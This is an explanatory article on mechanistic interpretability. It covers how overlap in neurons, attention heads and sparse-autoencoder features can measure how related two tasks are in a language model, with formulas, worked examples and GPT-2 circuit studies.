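# Shared neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features as a measure of how related two tasks are

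## What does it mean for two tasks to share features inside a model?

A large language model uses one set of internal parts for very different tasks, such as adding numbers and answering science questions. Two tasks share features inside the model when inputs from both engage some of the same parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use this overlap to measure how related two tasks are. Developers often train a finished model further on one narrow task, which can make it better or worse at tasks they didn't mean to change. If they could use shared features to predict which tasks would be affected, they would need much less training and testing.

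### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text and adds to that vector layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step at layer $l$ for the token at position $i$ as

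$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l-1}$ is the vector from the layer below, $a_i^{l}$ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's MLP block, a small feed-forward network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a part of layer 3 can directly affect a part of layer 20.

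An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and outputs $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head and leave the others in place.

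An MLP block works on one token position at a time. In its simplest form, and without a constant term, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_k \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\, v_k$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The neuron's activation on that token is $\sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$, and the neuron adds the fixed vector $v_k$, scaled by this activation, to the stream.

A model has far more neurons than attention heads and MLP blocks. The five models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 components, counting each attention head and each whole MLP block as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Two tasks that share an MLP block may share hardly any of the neurons inside it.

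### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for comparing tasks. Researchers have looked for better units with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few active entries from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was among the works that introduced the technique to language models in 2023.

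Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define an SAE by two functions. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder $f$ turns $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$ and nearly all of the numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by the matching column of $W_{dec}$ and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. An SAE feature is one of the $M$ entries. It has an activation value, $f_i(x)$, and a direction in the model's activation space, the column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$. Most authors call these entries "features", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents" because it is only a hypothesis that the entries match the concepts the model represents.

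Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, measured by $S$. In early SAEs, $S$ is the sum of the activation values, while in Gemma Scope it is the number of nonzero activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction of $x$.

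The number of features a task uses depends on two design choices in the sparse autoencoder, so these choices affect any later comparison of tasks. The first is the rule for when a feature counts as active. A ReLU encoder keeps every positive value, a TopK encoder keeps the $K$ largest, and the JumpReLU encoder in Gemma Scope zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each feature. The second is the size of the dictionary, which in Gemma Scope ranges from about 16,400 entries to about a million for the same model.

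### Tasks and fine-tuning

Here, a task is a set of inputs together with a rule for scoring the outputs. Li and Subramani's six tasks are typical. Each has 1,000 prompts with target answers, which the researchers use to find the relevant parts of the model, and 200 separate prompts, which they use to measure accuracy. An answer is correct when the model's most probable next token is the target.

This definition is narrower than the everyday one, so addition in digits and addition in words count as two tasks. The format of the answer is also part of the task, which can make two tasks look related just because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both require a yes or a no, and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish shared weighing of evidence from shared handling of the answer.

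Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. In the ordinary supervised kind, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, set it out, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\Theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(y \mid x; \Theta)]$$

which is small when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a high probability on input $x$. The base model is the model as it stands just before this training. It need not be fresh from pretraining: one of the models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tune is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

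### The proposal

The proposal is to choose one kind of unit (components, neurons or SAE features), run inputs from task A through the base model and record which units respond, then do the same for task B. The more the two records overlap, the more related the tasks are. This requires no fine-tuning.

We could instead ask people whether two tasks look alike, but they judge by subject matter and wording, and a model may group tasks quite differently. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that illustrate this. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, followed by the words "Robert gave a ring to", and has to name the recipient, Matthew. In the second, it reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil.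 These look different to a person because the first is an unfinished story about people and the second is a quiz question about objects.

Yet the same operation could solve both. The model has to detect a repeated word, use the repetition to choose among candidates earlier in the text, and copy the chosen one. The repeated name in the story rules out Robert, since he is the giver, while the repeated word "pencil" in the quiz points to the right candidate. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, uses mostly the same attention heads for the two tasks. Comparing the prompts would have given little reason to expect this overlap, and comparing scores would not have revealed it. The model ranked the recipient above the giver every time, but named the right colour in only 49.6% of cases, where guessing among the three colours would give about 33%.

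This evidence comes from one pair of tasks in one old model, and the researchers picked the pair because they suspected a common operation. It shows that reuse across dissimilar tasks can happen. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cautions against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

### Responding and mattering

"Respond" is ambiguous, and the same ambiguity runs throughout the literature. It can refer to activation overlap, the degree to which inputs from two tasks activate the same units, or to causal overlap, the degree to which the two tasks depend on the same units. Establishing causal overlap requires intervening on the model, because observation alone is not enough.

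The usual intervention takes three runs, which Rai and colleagues illustrate with capital cities. The researcher first runs a clean prompt about the capital of France and stores every activation, then does the same with a corrupted prompt about Italy. In the third run, the model gets the French prompt again, but the researcher replaces one unit's activation with its value from the Italian run. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the answer depended on that unit. Switching a unit off or replacing its activation like this is called ablation, and it tests whether the model needs the unit. Moving an activation from the French run into the Italian one instead tests whether the unit is enough by itself to restore "Paris". Doing one run per unit takes a lot of compute when a model has 300,000 neurons, so many studies use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each replacement from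 gradients. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every component.

Units are often active on a task without helping the model do it. In GPT2-Medium, the story task relies on a few heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues found that the same heads are active on the colour task, where they attend strongly to the colour words. But replacing their activations with those from a different input improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3%, so the heads had been hindering the task. A count of active heads would treat them as shared between the two tasks, while a measure based on intervention would exclude them.

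SAE features have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the standard loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations regardless of how the model uses them. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that, in models of artificial languages with exact grammars, most features had no causal effect on the computation. Even when a feature has an effect, it may not be the one its triggers suggest. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features that track input patterns in Gemma 2 rarely drive the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both their triggers and their effects, and finds that the description of the triggers often missed the effect. For example, one feature that responds to text about eligibility for programmes pushes the model towards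 the words "apply" and "file". Two tasks that mention eligibility could both activate this feature even if only one of them requires those words.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate features being active together as weak evidence about mechanism. They rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence, and say stronger claims need controls for the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error and for alternative pathways.

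Causal overlap is the better measure, but it also has faults. If a model has two routes to the same answer, it can lose a unit it was using and show no damage. Setting an activation to zero may also put the model in a state that never arose in training, in which case the damage reflects the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the unit. Li and Subramani also object that a unit may matter to both tasks simply because every task needs it. A causally shared unit therefore does not prove that the tasks share a method, and the overlap between two related tasks means little unless it is compared with the overlap between unrelated ones.

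### Three claims, and three kinds of change

Arguments for feature overlap tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones.
2. The units that a task engages before fine-tuning are the units that fine-tuning on that task changes.
3. The overlap between tasks A and B predicts how training on A affects B.

The first concerns the base model alone and could be true even if overlap were useless for predicting anything about training.

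The formula for an MLP block gives some reason to expect the second. The gradient that training uses to adjust a neuron's output vector $v_k$ is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient at the block's output. If a neuron stays at zero on all of a task's inputs, the gradient for that vector is therefore zero. But high activation doesn't guarantee a large adjustment, because if the model already does the task well, the loss is small and there is little to correct. Fine-tuning might just as well recruit units that the task had barely used.

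The third claim seems to follow from the other two, since training that alters A's units should affect any task that depends on them. But training on A could either help or harm B through the units they share. Zhang and colleagues combine versions of claims 2 and 3 in a single method. They put worked examples from the training data into the base model's prompt, use the SAE features that shift most to predict what fine-tuning will change, and then score other subjects by how strongly they activate those features. A higher score predicts a larger change in performance.

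Studies also use "change" in at least three senses. Fine-tuning can change a unit's weights, its activation on a given input, or its causal role, meaning how much worse the model performs without it. One of these can easily change without the others. If training alters only layer 5, a neuron in layer 20 keeps its weights but receives different input from the residual stream, so its activation may change a great deal. If training alters only a neuron's output vector $v_k$, its activation stays the same but its effect on the rest of the model changes. An SAE feature has no weights in the model, so studies of features have to measure activations or causal roles. Zhang and colleagues measure activations with the same SAE before and after fine-tuning, assuming that each feature still represents roughly the same thing.

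Changes in causal role are the easiest to miss. On the colour task, the heads that hinder GPT2-Medium are already active and already attend to the colour words. Fine-tuning on colour questions might sharpen their signal until the model depended on them, but a list of active heads would be the same before and after.

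## How is the overlap between two tasks calculated?

To calculate most measures of overlap, a researcher chooses inputs for each task and a kind of unit to count, scores every unit on each task, pools the scores over tokens and examples, selects the highest-scoring units for each task, and compares the two selections. Researchers make different choices at almost every step, so two overlap figures are comparable only if they result from the same choices.

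### Choosing the inputs

The simplest method is to run the model on ordinary examples of each task. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, compared languages rather than tasks, using 2,000 translated sentences per language. They warn that input the model can't interpret may activate neurons that handle unfamiliar or noisy text, so for a later stage they kept only words the model could translate correctly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied a similar filter to 46 tasks, keeping only items the model answered correctly.

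Any text activates many units, which is a larger problem that filtering doesn't solve. The post *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as a huge collection of circuits, small sets of units that each produce some behaviour. Some circuits, such as one that detects English text, run on a large share of inputs. A unit in that circuit would appear in the record of every English task and make unrelated tasks look alike.

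To exclude units that respond to general properties of the input, researchers use pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant detail. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe the same approach in brain imaging, where researchers identify language regions as areas that respond to well-formed sentences but not to lists of non-words. In their example for language models, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" calls for the verb "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". Both inputs are in English, have the same structure and mention a cabinet. A unit that responds only to these shared properties has about the same activation on both, so the difference between its two activations is close to zero. The remaining units are those whose activation depends on whether the noun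 is singular or plural.

The contrast also determines which part of the task the researcher measures. Li and Subramani use multiple-choice science questions, and their corrupted version keeps the question but reorders the answers so that a different letter is correct. A unit that helps the model recall the scientific fact may have the same activation on both versions and be excluded, even though the model needs it. The remaining units may mostly match answers to letters. Their colour-matching task uses the same kind of reordering, so some of its overlap with the science questions could come from this shared step. Several of Han and colleagues' logic tasks change only "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?", which favours units that process the question over units that carry out the inference.

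### Scoring units by their activity

The next step is to choose whether to compare components, neurons or SAE features. Some researchers also compare the connections between components, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these. Researchers then give each unit a score for each task.

One option is the firing rate, the share of tokens on which a unit's activation is above some cut $c$. If $a_k(t)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on token $t$, and the task's inputs contain $n$ tokens, then

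$$r_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_k(t) > c]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues set $c$ to zero. Another option is the mean activation,

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_k(t)$$

Mean activation and firing rate can give very different results. If one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token, and another has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere, both have a mean of 0.1, but their firing rates are 100% and 1%. The mean also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations, and a neuron with small activations can still have a large effect if its output vector is long.

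Zero is a natural threshold for an SAE feature because the encoder sets most features to exactly zero. It is less natural for neurons in recent models. Many of these models apply the SiLU function, $u \cdot \text{sigmoid}(u)$, which gives a small negative value when $u$ is negative, and then multiply the result by a second number that can have either sign. A strongly negative product changes the residual stream as much as a strongly positive one, but a rule that counts only positive values would classify the neuron as inactive.

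Attention heads have no usable threshold for separating active from inactive, because every head produces output on every input. A head's weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one at every position, so its output is always a weighted average of what it reads. This holds even when the head has nothing useful to move, and some heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. One such head in Llama-3.2-3B gives the opening token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt, according to Li and Subramani. A researcher could count a head as active when its output is larger than usual, but defining "usual" would require a reference text, and a large output might still have no effect on the answer. Whole MLP blocks have the same problem. Studies of these components therefore tend to score them by their effect on the answer, which measures causal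 overlap rather than activation overlap.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the gradient-based estimate of how the answer would change if a unit's corrupted activation replaced its clean one.

Let $M$ be a number that measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, such as the score it gives "are" minus the score it gives "is". Let $a_k(x)$ be the unit's activation on the clean input $x$, and $a_k(x')$ its activation on the corrupted input $x'$. For a small change in activation, the change in $M$ is roughly the change in activation multiplied by the slope of $M$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive the score this way, as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

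$$s_k = \big(a_k(x') - a_k(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_k}$$

The change in activation and the slope are single numbers for a neuron and vectors for a head, where their dot product gives one score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and the slope is 0.4. The score is $(0.5 - 2.0) \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so the method predicts that corrupting this neuron would lower the preference for "are" by 0.6. The score is zero if the neuron responds equally to both nouns or if its activation doesn't affect the verb, because one of the factors is then zero.

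The estimate can be poor when the change in activation is large. Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects with the real ones on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, and found them only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two kinds of failure that produce false negatives, where the method gives a low score to a unit that matters.

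One way to miss a unit is for the slope to be flat at the clean input. Suppose a neuron raises $M$ one for one until its activation reaches 1 and has no further effect above that. Its activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 0 would lower $M$ by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They developed it for connections, but it works in the same way for units. It takes the slope at several points between the two inputs and averages them:

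$$s_k^{IG} = \big(a_k(x') - a_k(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\big(z' + \tfrac{j}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_k}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two inputs, the vectors that the model first assigns to their tokens, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually five. If the neuron's activation rises evenly along this path, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first step and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. This is still short of the true $-1$, but it is no longer zero. Li and Subramani write the sum so that it starts at the corrupted input and stops one step before the clean one, which would give $-1.2$. Both versions miss the true value because five steps are coarse.

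Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores always had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real replacements, and that plain attribution patching did worse on every task. For subject–verb agreement, they used the plain scores to choose a set of connections and corrupted all the others. The model could not do the task at all until the set reached 1,000 connections, partly because choosing by these scores had left out the connection from the input to the first MLP block.

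The scoring method can affect which components are selected more than the task does. Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching, which multiplies the same difference in activation by a modified gradient. The components that relevance patching and EAP-IG selected for the same task overlapped less than those EAP-IG selected for two different tasks. Comparing two tasks scored with different methods would therefore reveal very little about the tasks.

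### Pooling and selecting

Each unit now has a score for every token of every example, and the researcher has to reduce these scores to one per task. Li and Subramani add up the scores at all token positions. Han and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This captures the units that produce the answer but can miss units that contribute earlier, such as one that marks "keys" as plural when the model processes that word.

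Pooling scores over examples gives different results depending on whether the scores keep their signs. If a unit helps by 0.5 on half of the examples and hurts by 0.5 on the rest, its signed average is zero and its average absolute score is 0.5. Syed and colleagues use absolute scores, so they can select units that consistently hurt performance. Han and colleagues add up signed scores and keep only units that help. The heads that slightly hinder GPT2-Medium on the colour task could therefore count as causally shared with the story task under Syed and colleagues' rule but not under Han and colleagues' rule.

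Li and Subramani use a vote instead of an average. They select the top $K$% of units separately for each example, then keep the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of these selections. A unit with a very large effect on only a few examples can be selected by an average, but the vote will exclude it. When $K$ was 10% and $P$ was 50%, the neurons that passed the vote made up a median of only 3.9% of the selection for a single example.

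After averaging, the researcher must choose how many units to keep, and the overlap depends heavily on this cut-off. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of the neurons that help (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). Hanna and colleagues keep the smallest set they can find that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when they corrupt everything else, so a task that needs more of the model gets a larger set.

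### Comparing the two selections

This example uses invented firing rates for a model with ten neurons. A rule selects every neuron with a firing rate above 0.5.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Task A selects {1, 2, 3, 4} and task B selects {3, 4, 5}. They share neurons 3 and 4.

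The most common measure is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two tasks' sets have two neurons in common and five distinct neurons in total, so the index is 2/5. The index is symmetric, so swapping A and B doesn't change it. It also tends to be lower than people expect. For example, when two sets are the same size and share half their neurons, the index is 1/3.

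Containment divides the shared units by the size of one task's set:

$$C(B \text{ in } A) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

The containment of B in A is 2/3, and the containment of A in B is 2/4, or 1/2. Containment is not symmetric, which makes it a better fit for questions about fine-tuning. If training on a task changed all of that task's neurons, training on A would change two thirds of B's neurons, and training on B would change half of A's. But a very large set contains much of every other set, so containment can be high even when two tasks have little in common. In GPT-2 small, the set for naming the category of an object (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") was much larger than the rest. Hanna and colleagues found that containment overstated that task's similarity to several others, including naming a year later than a given year.

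Cosine similarity skips the selection step and compares the full activation profiles, the lists of scores for all units. If $u$ and $v$ are the profiles of the two tasks,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The cosine is symmetric, and for the firing rates in the table it is 0.71. It uses information that selection discards, such as neuron 5 firing on 40% of task A's tokens. But because firing rates are never negative, the cosine can't be negative, and a few units with high rates in both tasks can dominate it. Xu and colleagues compute the cosine over only the shared neurons. In this example those are neurons 3 and 4, and the cosine rises to 0.96 because every neuron on which the tasks differ is left out.

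### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two tasks can share units by luck, and they share more when each selects more. Suppose each task selects a random fraction $p$ of all units, independently of the other. A given unit is in both sets with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. With many units, the expected Jaccard index is close to the ratio of these:

$$E[J] \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

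The overlap index expected by chance is 0.176 when each task selects 30% of units, 0.053 at 10%, and 0.0005 at 0.1%. An index of 0.05 is no better than chance for the top 10% of components, but it is a hundred times chance for the top 0.1% of neurons. In a model with 300,000 neurons, two random selections of 0.1% would each contain 300 neurons and share less than one on average.

When the selected fractions are different, say $p$ and $q$, the formula becomes $pq/(p + q - pq)$. In the ten-neuron example this is about 0.21. The observed index of 0.4 is higher, but with so few neurons the difference means little. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of each possible overlap between random sets of fixed sizes, and random sets of four and three neurons out of ten share at least two neurons one time in three. Researchers often leave out this calculation. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto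 similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) note that biologists, who routinely use the same index to compare where species occur, have seldom tested whether its values are statistically significant.

Two tasks can pass this test without being specially related, because the test assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected. Suppose each task selects 10% of units. Half of those are general-purpose units that respond to all text and are the same for every task, and the other half are random. The tasks have no special relation, but their expected Jaccard index is 0.36, almost seven times the chance value of 0.053. With thousands of units, a hypergeometric test would give this overlap a tiny p-value. Hanna and colleagues applied such a test to components in GPT-2 small, and most pairs of tasks passed, including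 pairs with no obvious connection.

Contrasting pairs reduce this problem but do not remove it. The first MLP block's output changes whenever a word changes, and much of the later computation depends on that output, so the block is likely to score highly for any task and any contrast.

### Better comparisons

Unrelated tasks provide a more demanding baseline. If A and B have an overlap of 0.4, and A has an overlap of 0.38 with unrelated tasks, general-purpose units probably account for most of the 0.4. The unrelated tasks should have the same format, prompt length and type of answer as B, or the comparison may only detect a difference in format. The researcher also has to decide which tasks are unrelated before looking at the overlaps. Han and colleagues did this by assigning each task to one of four domains, based on which network in the human brain supports that kind of thinking. They acknowledge,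 however, that many of the individual tasks have not been tested on people.

Random sets can also serve as a baseline if they resemble the real ones. Li and Subramani draw random control sets with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the task's own set. They use these controls to judge the damage from ablation, but the same matching would improve a test of overlap. MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of those selected for a task, so random sets drawn without regard to type would contain far too few blocks and overlap too little. Matching by type still treats general-purpose heads like any other head, so a stricter test would also match units by layer and by how strongly they respond to unrelated text.

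With enough tasks, a researcher can shuffle domain labels instead. Han and colleagues subtracted the average overlap between domains from the average overlap within domains, then repeated the calculation after each of 10,000 shuffles of the labels among the tasks. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance grouping is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling doesn't change the overlaps themselves, so units that every task uses raise both averages alike.

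However, shuffling needs many tasks. Six tasks can form three pairs in only 15 ways, so even a perfect result has a 1 in 15 probability of arising by chance. The test also doesn't show why the tasks in a group overlap. Physics questions mention objects and social questions mention people, so the overlap within each group could come from shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore ran separate controls for the similarity of the prompts.

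## Do similar tasks use the same attention heads?

In some small models, tasks that require the same operation share most of their important attention heads. In larger models, different heads may perform the same operation for each task, so any measure that counts shared units could understate how related the tasks are.

This line of work began with *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small does the story task, in which the model names the recipient of a gift. The
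circuit has 26 attention heads. Merullo and colleagues then looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for the colour task, in which the model names the colour of one of three objects. They used the larger model because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's activation shows whether the head matters, but not how its effect reaches the answer. The head might act on the output directly, or it might change what a later head does. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of the story prompt. Prompt A ends with "Robert gave a ring to" and prompt B ends with "Matthew gave a ring to", so the right answers differ. The method takes four runs:

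1. Run the model on prompt A and store every activation.
2. Do the same for prompt B.
3. Run prompt B again, but give one head (the sender) its activation from prompt A. Hold every later head at its stored value from prompt B, except for the head whose response is of interest (the receiver). Recompute the receiver's activation, which now includes the sender's influence, and store it.
4. Run prompt B once more with this new value in the receiver, and measure how far the model's preference between the two names moves.

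Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that act directly on it, then the heads that act on those, and so on. They let the MLP blocks recompute in every run, so their circuits for these two tasks contain only attention heads.

### The two circuits

In the story task, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. (An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it.) Three inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the mover heads' attention to "Robert". The mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it to the output. Another head, the negative mover, attends to the second "Robert" and makes that name less likely. The negative mover had the largest direct effect on the output of any head.

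The colour task starts and ends the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads link "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the list, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The middle step uses three content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. They carry information about the question to the end of the prompt, which steers the mover heads towards one of the colours. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

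### How large is the overlap?

Merullo and colleagues counted a head as part of a circuit if it was in the top 2% at some stage of the search. By this rule, the two tasks share 25 heads. The story circuit also has the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, for a total of 29, and the colour circuit also has the three content gatherers, for a total of 28. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and the reported overlap of 78% is their Jaccard index, 25/32.

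GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 2 heads ($29 \times 28 / 384 \approx 2.1$). Even if both circuits could draw on only half of the model's heads, the expected overlap would be just over 4, so chance can't explain an overlap of 25. The exact percentage is less certain, because the researchers chose 2% as the smallest cutoff that kept the heads they had already identified in both circuits.

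In a task included for contrast, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to complete the year with a number above 32. Path patching found a circuit of 18 components for this task. The colour task uses 4 of them (22%) and the story task uses 3 (17%).

These figures are not comparable with the 78% because they are containments, which divide by the size of the year task's circuit alone, and because half of the 18 components are MLP blocks, which the search could not have found for the other two tasks. If we count only heads, the year task uses 9 and shares 4 with the colour task, which is a containment of 44% and a Jaccard index of 0.12. The story and colour tasks are much closer on both measures. The story circuit contains 89% of the colour circuit's heads, and the Jaccard index is 0.78.

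Still, 4 shared heads are about six times as many as expected by chance. Three of the four are induction heads, which are useful whenever a prompt contains repeated text. Similarly, 4 of the 7 heads used in a task on capital cities ("The capital of France is") are mover heads that are also used in the story and colour tasks. Some heads evidently do general jobs, and Li and Subramani later found that quite different tasks share components in newer models too.

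### Active heads that do not help

The three inhibition heads are active on the colour task but slightly hinder it. On the story task, they depend on a name being repeated. The colours in the list don't repeat, and the heads spread their attention over all of them, as well as over the answer to a worked example earlier in the prompt. They don't tend to single out the wrong colours. Counting these three heads as shared would raise the Jaccard index from 0.78 to 0.88.

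Merullo and colleagues then tested whether this part of the circuit would work if given the right signal. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and intervening on the negative mover alone raised it to 78.1%.

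The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was bound to raise accuracy.

The effect on the mover heads is more informative, since the researchers didn't alter those directly. After the intervention, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours (down 8.7% on average) and slightly more to the right one (up 2.7%). Inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way on the story task. The connection between the two groups therefore also works on colour questions, but without the intervention the model sends a poor signal through it, which neither an activity count nor a causal count captures.

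### Continuing a sequence

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared three tasks that are much more alike. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months, with other words between the items. In one prompt, people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to give the next month. Each task had 1,536 prompts. To find each circuit, the researchers removed one component at a time by replacing its activation with an average from scrambled sequences. They left a component out if the model kept at least 80% of its preference for the right answer over the sequence's last item.

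The table compares the heads in these circuits with each other and with the 26 heads of the story circuit in the same model. The last two columns are calculated from the set sizes and the model's total of 144 heads.

| Pair of tasks | Heads in each | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals, number words | 14, 19 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Numerals, months | 14, 13 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
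| Number words, months | 19, 13 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Numerals, story | 14, 26 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Number words, story | 19, 26 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| Months, story | 13, 26 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.05 |

The sequence tasks share far more heads with each other than expected by chance, but their overlap with the story task is about at chance level. The method may explain part of this gap, because Wang and colleagues found the story circuit with path patching rather than by removing components one at a time. The numerals and story circuits share two heads: a duplicate-token head and a head that *Talking Heads* (2024) lists as one of four known inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

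Four heads are important in all three sequence circuits, and removing any one of them from a circuit cut that circuit's performance by 28 to 79%. One is the duplicate-token head. Another detects items that are in order. When Lan and colleagues mixed ordered months with scrambled numerals, this head linked the months to each other but did not link the numerals. A third passes this information to the end of the prompt, and the fourth, a successor head, promotes the next item.

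The successor head behaves somewhat differently on different tasks. For 87% of numerals, its five strongest outputs include the next numeral. Given a month, it sometimes promotes the next rank, such as "third" after "February", but it doesn't promote the next month. The months task still depends on this head, so other parts of the model presumably turn the rank into a month.

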